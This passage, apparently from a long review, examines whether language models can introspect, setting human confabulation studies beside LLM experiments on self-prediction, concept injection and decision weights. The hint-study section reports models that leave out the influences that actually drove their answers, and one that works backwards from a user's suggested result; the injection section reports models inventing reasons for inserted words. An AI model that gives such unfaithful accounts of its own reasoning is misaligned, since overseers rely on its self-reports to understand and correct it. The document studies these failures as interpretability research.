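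Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw the more drastic conclusion that a language model's sentences have no meaning. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, believing that it is an animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said. They extend this to all words, since any string of letters could mean countless things under some convention, and speakers' intentions are needed to select one. They argue that language models have no such intentions. On this view, Haiku's statement that it carried the one is neither true nor false.

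Other philosophers reply that a model can borrow meanings from the people whose language it uses, much as a person can refer to Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a borrowed meaning still depends on an intention, but someone else's. If Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, the speaker's intention determines what she reports.

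Their argument is strongest where a sentence is ambiguous and the context doesn't resolve it. But a model may well have different features active when it writes "bat" in a text about caves than in one about cricket, and these features could partly determine what the word means, as Sita's intention does. Whether they do depends on what the features represent, which raises the problem of the rabbit again.

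If the words in a self-report have their usual meanings, indeterminacy is a much smaller problem than it first appears. Quine's reinterpretations swap the objects that words refer to but leave the truth of whole sentences unchanged, so they cannot turn a true report into a false one. An interpreter also can't easily make Haiku's report true by taking "carry" to refer to its rough-size path. The model uses the same word when it explains written sums, and those explanations would make no sense with the new meaning.

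Reports about content are more exposed to this indeterminacy. Suppose the model says that it was thinking of rabbits and not of hares, but the feature responds to both. If neither training nor prediction settles whether the responses to hares are errors, the report may be neither true nor false. Quine thought that most statements about people's beliefs correspond to states of the nervous system, but that for some, such as a professed belief in the essential nobility of man, there may be nothing in the person's nerves or behaviour that determines whether the statement is true. A researcher who scores every self-report as right or wrong will record some of these cases as failures of self-knowledge, even though there was no fact for the system to know.

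Crispin Wright has suggested that in some cases the self-report could itself help to settle the question. On his view, a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends, and he thinks meaning is similar enough for the account to help explain it too. That would explain why Jones has authority about what she means by "plus". Wright takes the notion of judgement for granted, so applying his view to a language model would first require showing that the model makes judgements. His proposal also covers only intentions and meanings, not the steps of a calculation, so even if Haiku sincerely judged that it had carried the one, that judgement would not make it true.

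## What makes a self-description a report of internal processes

Suppose someone asks a model newer than Haiku how it added 36 and 59. The model describes the two paths that researchers found in Haiku, and tracing confirms that it used them too. Its answer is true, but it may only be repeating an article about Haiku from its training text. In that case it would have given the same answer even if it had carried the one, and a user's belief in that answer would be true only by luck.

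### Four conditions

The table lists four conditions that a self-description can meet. Each of the first three cases meets the condition in its row and any above it, but fails the next one down. The last case meets all four.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true of the internal state or process. | A model says that it is a transformer, a common type of neural network, because its developers trained it to say so. |
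| Dependence | The state helps to cause the description, so a different state would have led to a different description. | A model rereads a sentence it has written and correctly infers from the style how much randomness went into it. |
| Internality | This influence does not run through the system's reading of its own output. | A model has an active feature for French and reports that it is processing French, but the user's question is plainly in French. |
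| Privileged access | The system does better than an observer who has the same outside evidence. | A person silently thinks of a number from 1 to 100 and then says which it was. |

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets out the first three conditions, calls dependence "grounding", and gives the transformer example. Accuracy has to be judged against something other than the description itself to avoid Quine's circle. Researchers can test dependence by intervention. In the French case, they could replace the feature for French with one for Spanish. If the model then answered "Spanish", its report would depend on the feature, and the model would not yet have written anything to reread. But the user would still learn only what was already obvious from the question.

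The idea of privileged access comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, since people know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour or consulting outside evidence.

Whether a system can describe itself more accurately than an observer can depends on what the observer can see. A model could learn something about itself by rereading a reasoning trace hidden from the user, and would then do better than the user even though it was only reading its own output. If the user could read the trace too, this advantage would disappear. A system can also do better because it has memorised a fact that the observer was never told, such as an unpublished detail of its own design. Its description would then depend on the memorised fact rather than on the design detail itself.

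### A model's estimate of its own temperature

The example in the table of a model that rereads its own sentence comes from a dispute about sampling temperature. A language model does not pick its next token outright. The network gives every candidate a score, and the software then draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At a temperature T, the probability of a candidate with the score s is

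e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/T) over all candidates).

If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73 per cent at 1, and 66 per cent at 1.5. The text therefore becomes stranger and less predictable as the temperature rises. Whoever calls the model sets the temperature, which the software applies only after the network has computed its scores, so the network has no direct access to the setting.

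Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model can introspect on its temperature. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. In both cases, the temperature affected the sentence, and the model inferred its report from the sentence.

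Comșa and Shanahan call this definition lightweight, but it does exclude some self-reports. When they asked a later Gemini model for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, the model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They thought a charitable reader might match some of the other steps to processes in the network. But they did not count the account as introspection, because imitation of human writers explained it far better than any link to the model's internal states.

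In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected that the definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped to cause it, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the third party's computation because someone with full access to a network could eventually work out anything about it.

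They also tested the temperature example on two GPT and two Gemini models. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always judged its temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. A model that writes a factual sentence at a low temperature will therefore be right, but it would have given the same answer at a high temperature. Its answer therefore fails dependence as well as internality.

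In a second study, Song and colleagues compared a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than one another's, and none did better than chance.

Every model was guessing, so this second result provides little evidence about whether models have privileged access to their temperature. It is more direct evidence against the claim that models can judge their temperature at all, though Comșa and Shanahan had said that they were offering an illustration, not measuring accuracy. Their Gemini models were no longer available to retest. The thermometer objection doesn't depend on the experiment, because even a model that judged its temperature perfectly from its own sentences would be doing something that anyone else could do with the same sentences.

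### Whether such access would be introspection

Researchers have not settled on one definition of introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a dispute between a "thin" and a "thick" notion of it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines it as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy, meaning its tendencies to respond in certain ways. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that many people treat privileged access as a prerequisite, but takes no position on whether models have it without special training.

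Lindsey also requires a metacognitive representation, which is an internal representation of a state as one's own. In one hypothetical case, researchers stimulate the part of a model that makes it likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the ordinary phrase "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate and depends on the stimulated state. The influence is also internal, since an observer who saw only the question could not have guessed the word. But the model did not register its own state before producing the word, so its reply reveals the state without reporting it, much as a blush reveals embarrassment.

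This requirement is hard to test, and Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. Researchers can ask the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an urge to say "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criteria. But a correct "yes" may show only that the model registered something unusual, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out.

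The philosopher Daria Zakharova would not accept any of this as introspection in current models. *Missing the Subject* gives three arguments, each meant to be sufficient on its own. One is that introspection takes time and needs a subject that persists through it. A language model produces a conversation in separate steps, perhaps in different data centres, connected mainly by a written record that the system rereads each time. Zakharova compares its first-person statements to the diary of a fictional character, who does not exist however detailed the diary is.

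In her second argument, Zakharova observes that people can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but they can't sensibly think "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" A model that judges its temperature from a sentence can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because another system might have written the sentence. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads a muddled paragraph and concludes that whoever wrote it was anxious. Her third argument is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so self-monitoring alone does not make a process introspective.

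The argument about misidentification works well against the temperature example, but it doesn't obviously extend to reports that meet the condition of internality. If a path inside the network carries information only about that network's current state, the model can't confuse itself with another system. Zakharova also acknowledges the possible reply that a subject might exist for a single forward pass and introspect during it. Experiments would then need to establish whether models contain suitable paths.

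Her third argument is harder to answer, but it shows that the question of whether a model has self-knowledge has been mixed with the question of whether its statements reveal how it works. A laptop that displays its processor's temperature gives an accurate reading that depends on the processor, does not come from rereading earlier readings, and is better than an onlooker's guess. Few people would say that the laptop introspects or has a self to know about, but its display is still good evidence of how hot the processor is. Self-knowledge requires more than the four conditions, but a model's statements can reveal how it works even if there is no persistent subject.

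For that purpose, accuracy, dependence and internality matter most, and privileged access is mainly useful as a test for them. If a system consistently describes itself better than equally capable observers who have the same outside evidence, it is probably using information from inside. If it does no better, it may still be using such information, like the model that reports processing French, but the comparison gives observers no reason to think so.

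### Stockings and job applicants

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson proposed the same test for people nearly fifty years earlier, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that a person's correct report of what influenced them shows awareness of that influence only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who know only a general description of the situation and the response.

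In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices by changing how the garments smelled. They could only speculate about why position mattered, suggesting that people might have been shopping around and so held off from choosing the garments they saw first.

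In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. One was "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. But their answers did not match the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

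Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may not have examined his enjoyment. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked had been there. His answer could easily be true. On this account, self-reports should be about as accurate as an observer's guesses, which are good only when the real causes are plausible.

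Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor, then rated her on four qualities. Five details varied between versions of the file, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had affected each of their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file said how such details would affect ratings like these. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

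| Quality rated | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy for clients' problems | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |

The participants' reports were very accurate for intelligence, where people can use common sense to guess which details should matter, but observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three qualities, the participants did no better than the observers, and neither group knew much about what had affected the ratings.

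This is fairly strong evidence that the participants shared a theory with the observers, but weaker evidence that they had no access to their own mental processes. Each correlation compares average reports about only five details, and averages can hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. The researchers could not identify such individuals because each woman read only one version of the file, so they could not tell how she would have rated another. Critics also raised statistical objections, and a reanalysis of this study found signs of access.

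Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they turned out to be no better than their participants at predicting the effects. They also conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes of a choice. In that case, a shopper who gave another reason could have been right about the more important cause.

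*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics draw the wrong lesson from the stockings experiment because they misunderstand what introspection is supposed to give access to. A shopper could plausibly know that she chose the last pair because it struck her as the softest, without knowing that its position made it seem softest. Her report would accurately describe one step in her mental process but omit the step before it.

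### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows an effect across a group of shoppers, but not which shoppers were affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Three times in each series of 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

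Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. The rest mostly explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some of their reasons could apply only to the substituted face, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. This is confabulation, an explanation of one's own behaviour that does not draw on what produced it, however sincere or fluent. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a woman who was not smiling, so they had evidently retained something about their real choice.

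Johansson and colleagues had independent raters compare people's explanations for choosing faces they had not actually chosen with explanations of real choices. The two did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence, so an observer cannot use these qualities to tell a confabulation from a genuine report. People who believe they chose a face will presumably sound the same whether or not they are right, so the similarity does not show that the explanations of real choices were also confabulated.

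Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports a similar result with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit.

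Split-brain patients are a more extreme case. Surgeons cut the main connection between their hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, so a patient can respond to something that only the right hemisphere has seen but be unable to name it. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

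The left hemisphere had no information about the snow, but it could see the shovel and supplied a reason for it. People with intact brains explained the wrong photograph similarly, by starting from the choice they appeared to have made. Both explanations fail internality because the speaker looks at an outcome and works out what would make sense of it, as Gemini did with its sentence about elephants. Neither experiment shows how often people do this when nobody has tricked them or cut the connection between their hemispheres.

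### What people can report

Self-reports vary in how much the speaker has to reconstruct. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. In their account, speaking changes how people think only if the instructions make them report something they would not otherwise have attended to.

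Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say "24 times 6 is 144, 24 times 30 is 720, so 864". They have to keep 144 and 720 in mind to add them, so they can report both numbers. But they cannot say how they recalled that 4 times 6 is 24. Nisbett and Wilson cite a similar example, in which people asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name can only answer that it just came to them.

The two positions are therefore more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. The shoppers had to name the cause of their choice after making it, whereas Ericsson and Simon meant reports of people's thoughts as they occur. If the shoppers never considered position, thinking aloud would not have revealed its influence either. But it might have revealed that they compared the pairs from left to right and that each one seemed a little better than the last.

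Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a process, or coached them. Petitmengin (2006), in *Describing one's subjective experience in the second person*, set out an interview method for helping untrained people become aware of their experience and describe it precisely. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried a form of coaching by repeating the experiment with swapped photographs and having an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

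The result makes it hard to argue that people have nothing to consult but plausible theories. However, it directly shows only that participants could tell which face they had chosen. An interview that draws attention to a choice might help them remember the face without helping them learn why they preferred it. To show that the reasons they recalled were the real ones, researchers would have to influence the choice in a known way, as the word pairs did, and find that guided participants could identify the influence.

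### Interpreting oneself

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished between the causes of people's behaviour, which they thought people often had to infer, and private facts such as what someone is attending to. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people also infer their own attitudes, meaning their beliefs, desires, intentions, judgements and decisions. In his interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory, people know these attitudes by interpreting themselves with the same abilities they use to interpret others. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), the only difference the theory allows is that people have some sensory evidence about themselves that nobody else has, such as their own inner speech and visual imagery.

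Suppose Anna silently says to herself, "I'll ring my brother tonight". Carruthers thinks she is aware of the sentence, whereas most people would say she is aware of her intention. On his view, she interprets the sentence as expressing an intention, much as her husband would if she said it aloud, and does so too quickly to notice. She usually knows her own mind better than her husband does, because she hears many more such sentences. But she may still misread one, for example if she has no real intention of ringing and only likes to think of herself as someone who would.

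The National Humanities Center article denies that self-knowledge can be called direct in the way that seeing a table can. Many philosophers say that people see tables directly, even though seeing takes a great deal of processing, because "directly" describes the person's relation to the table and not the workings of the visual system. A defender of direct access might argue that self-knowledge can likewise be direct even if it depends on fast, unconscious processing. But the traditional claim is that people know their own thoughts in a quite different way from other people's, and that claim is false if the same kind of interpretation produces both, however direct self-knowledge feels.

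The human experiments fit this view well. Someone holding the wrong photograph has misleading evidence and draws the natural conclusion from it. The people who think aloud accurately are reporting inner speech and images, which people can know about according to the theory. But the experiments also fit the rival view that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access to their attitudes. Evidence against Carruthers would have to come from people who reliably knew what they had decided without any inner speech, image, feeling or behaviour from which they could have inferred it. Such evidence would be very difficult to get, because a participant could always have had a fleeting image that nobody recorded.

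If Carruthers is right, a person's representational model is an explanatory model built from within. It uses the same method as an outside observer's model but draws on different evidence, and it can be wrong about the operational model for the same reasons. People who know their intentions by listening to their inner speech would arguably fail the internality condition that many researchers impose on language models, because inner speech is something like a person's own output. Comșa and Shanahan defend their definition on related grounds, saying that it matches accounts of human introspection as a theory of mind turned on oneself.

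Anna would still have privileged access to her intention, because her husband cannot hear her inner speech. A model that works out its temperature from a sentence on the screen has no such advantage over a person reading the same sentence.

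## How well language models' self-reports match their internals

Nisbett and Wilson could compare what people said about a choice with what had influenced similar people on average, but they could not observe anyone's internal processes. Researchers who test language models can compare a self-report with the model's behaviour, with a cause they introduced themselves, or with measurements of the network. A match supports a different conclusion in each case.

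| What researchers check the report against | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | The report describes a pattern in the behaviour | Whether whatever produces the behaviour also produces the report |
| A cause that the researchers planted | The report responds to that cause | Whether the model can report causes that nobody planted |
| Measurements of the network | The report agrees with the researchers' account of the mechanism | Whether that account is right |

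### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can predict how they would respond to a prompt without actually responding. They fine-tuned the models for this task, training them further on a narrow set of examples. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Interpretability*, each model then predicted its own responses better than other models could. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that each model even predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on those responses.

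This looks like privileged access, but the access may be very limited. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model could compute its response internally and then extract the property it was asked about. Similarly, a person can predict whether she would answer a riddle in one word or two by solving it in her head and counting the words, without learning anything about how she solves riddles.

A model may not need privileged access to report on itself better than other models can report on it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is well formed. According to the summary by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting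 on itself.

Suppose model A's judgements about grammar fit A's own use of language better than model B's judgements do. If the judgements of a close relative of A fit A's use just as well, then similarity is enough to explain A's advantage over B, and A needs no special source of information. The negative result concerns fairly small models, so larger ones might do better, but a fair comparison still has to include close relatives of the model.

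In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested models' reports of their broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as taking risks, then asked the models about themselves. The models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although neither the examples nor the conversation stated them.

Plunkett and colleagues point out two possible explanations for this. The models may have had some access to the tendency, or the training that made them take risks may also have made them call themselves risk-takers. The second could happen if people in the original training text who gamble also tend to call themselves gamblers. The model's description would then be accurate but not based on any examination of how the model makes decisions.

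### Reported and estimated decision weights

Plunkett and colleagues made the reports harder to guess by asking for numbers. They invented 100 choosers who each made one kind of decision, such as "Macbeth", who chose between flats, and "Thor", who chose between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for flats, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The chooser took the option with the higher weighted sum of attributes, all measured on a common scale.

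They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, on 50 choices by each chooser, without ever mentioning the weights. The models then made 50 new choices on behalf of each chooser. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. This method looks for the weights w that best fit the formula

probability of choosing a over b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))),

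where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two options' values for attribute i. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only the weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have reread their choices, because the conversations contained none. Common sense would not have helped much either, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions of the original models, whose answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

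The reports were therefore informative but far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the estimated ones. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation previously found in people was about 0.80.

However, the estimated weights only summarise the choices. Suppose natural light has a weight of 60 and quiet a weight of 40. Flat A scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for quiet, and flat B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A system could total each flat's weighted scores, getting 74 for A and 56 for B, which puts A ahead by 18. Or it could compare the flats one attribute at a time. A gains 30 on light and loses 12 on quiet, so it is again ahead by 18. The two procedures always agree, so regression yields the same weights for both, and a report of "60 for light, 40 for quiet" is equally accurate about both. Regression would also produce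 five weights for a system that used none and chose the flat most like those chosen in its training examples.

A match with the estimated weights therefore shows that the report fits the behaviour. To show that it describes the process, researchers would also need evidence that the internal state that drives the choices also produces the report. If they changed that state so that light affected the choices less, the reported weight for light should fall too. They would also need to check any report about the steps, such as "I gave each flat a total and compared them", against the network itself. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models introspect, and that fine-tuning might have separately instilled a disposition to give the right numbers.

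### Hints that go unmentioned

When researchers plant a cause, they know at least one thing that influenced the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, studied whether models mention such influences in their reasoning traces. A typical test compares a model's answers to a question with and without an added hint. If the hint changes the answer but the model gives only other reasons in its written reasoning, it has left out something that affected the answer. Haiku's cosine calculation, in which the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, is one such case, and tracing also showed how the suggestion took effect.

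Nisbett and Bellows could not tell what had influenced any one participant. This design largely avoids that problem because a language model can answer a question with and without the hint, starting fresh each time. Researchers can therefore find out whether the hint mattered in that case, if they account for randomness in sampling.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, cite both studies as evidence that models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined their decisions. The findings are a good reason not to treat a reasoning trace as a complete list of influences, but they are weaker evidence about what models can report. Plunkett and colleagues note that these studies usually examine what models mention spontaneously, and a model that left out a hint might still have identified its influence if asked.

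A model that does mention the hint has not shown much self-knowledge either, because anyone who reads the prompt can see the hint and guess that it may have affected the answer.

### Concepts injected into activations

Lindsey changed a model's activations directly, so that the cause was not visible in the conversation. For example, he obtained a pattern representing bread by recording the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for prompts about other words. Adding this pattern to a model's activations makes the model more likely to talk about bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the pattern while the model processed the question and answered.

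The best results came from Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable models at the time. With 50 randomly selected words, Opus 4.1 both reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. This was at the most effective injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models he tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

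To check whether the injection simply made the model say "yes" more often, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to do so. To test this, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

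The model's ability to detect injected concepts depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the proportion of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Random patterns had to be much stronger than concepts to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

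In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though it were the model's own answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually replied that it was an accident. But when he injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the word, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have this effect.

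The model's made-up reasons resemble those of the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. Those people judged from the photograph in their hands, but the model's judgement depended partly on its earlier activations, which nobody could have inferred from the text. That judgement was still false, because Lindsey had altered those activations.

### What the models detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* disputes that models recognise what was injected. The researchers repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4 and 54 per cent of injections and correctly named between 1 and 14 per cent. These percentages leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce. Llama detected at most 32 per cent and correctly named at most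 13 per cent. Neither model reported a thought when the researchers injected nothing.

Qwen misidentified the injected concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of those wrong guesses were "apple". Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected concept. A model that had partly identified "bread" should make related guesses, such as "cake". The researchers concluded that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

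On this view, the correct names come from the injection, which pushes the model towards the word. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it named the right concept far less often. In another test, having the model say the concept's name earlier in the conversation raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 18 percentage points, but detection by only 11. A reply such as "Yes, and it is about bread" may therefore combine a genuine detection with a word the model says only because of the injection.

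The paper also included stricter controls than Lindsey's. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore focused on layers where this rarely happened. At one of these layers, Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. So some of its "yes" answers to the original question probably reflect a readiness to agree with strange suggestions in this setting. But at these layers Qwen said "yes" to the original question more often than to any of the others, so this readiness does not seem to explain all of those answers.

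In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that models do have information about the content of an injected concept. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening exchange, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. They had chosen the wording of the exchange in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from odd wording. Because the injection was also no longer pushing it towards the concept, the model had to rely on the intermediate results that language models store for earlier text to avoid recomputing them.

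When asked a plain question, the model had a 0.3 per cent probability of saying "yes" with an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one.

They also had the model pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. Under the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, roughly enough to narrow nine options to three. The model identified "programming" almost every time it was injected, and "death" and "truth" more than 85 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

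The figures for the list come from scores in a late layer of the network, not from the model's final answers. The signal weakened in the last few layers, so the experiment is better evidence that the network contains the information than that the model reports it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* objects that an injected concept may score highly because the injection raised its probability, not because the model recognised it. The model had to answer with a number, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

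Other results suggest caution. Injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, this effect was larger than for the question about injection. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The document that helped Qwen reduced a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

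*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Google's Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. Soon after the layer where the injection occurs, various features respond to disturbances in different directions. These features suppress others, called gates, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts in later layers. This supports the view that detecting an injection and identifying it are different abilities, though the parts responsible for naming may still have real information about the concept.

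The study also examined when the ability appears in training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma answered "yes" in about 42 per cent of trials whether or not there was an injection. A similar model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has public copies from each stage of training. It could not distinguish trials with an injection from those without after fine-tuning to imitate good answers. It could do so only after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the better one more likely than the worse one. The pairs did not have to cover any particular subject, including introspection. Perhaps this training makes models reliably answer "no" to odd questions, which makes the effect of an injection easier to detect.

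Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, it detected 64 per cent of injections at a fairly low strength, up from 11 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7 per cent. So when a model says it notices nothing, that is poor evidence that it has no relevant information.

Together these experiments are good evidence that some models can detect certain disturbances in their own activations. They are much weaker evidence that models can report on their ordinary processing, because a model could detect a disturbance without having any information about how it normally works. For example, none of the experiments suggests that a model could report the steps by which it adds two numbers.

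### When choices and reports share a cause

Atkinson and colleagues returned to the task of choosing flats as Macbeth, this time with models whose internals they could examine. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and saved copies during training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences without being trained to do so, though long after it had learned to act on them.

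This gave the researchers two models that made similar choices but differed greatly in how well they described those choices. On top of each copy, they trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on new choosers. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both chose well but only the one built on the later copy reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning that the same parts mattered in the same proportions.

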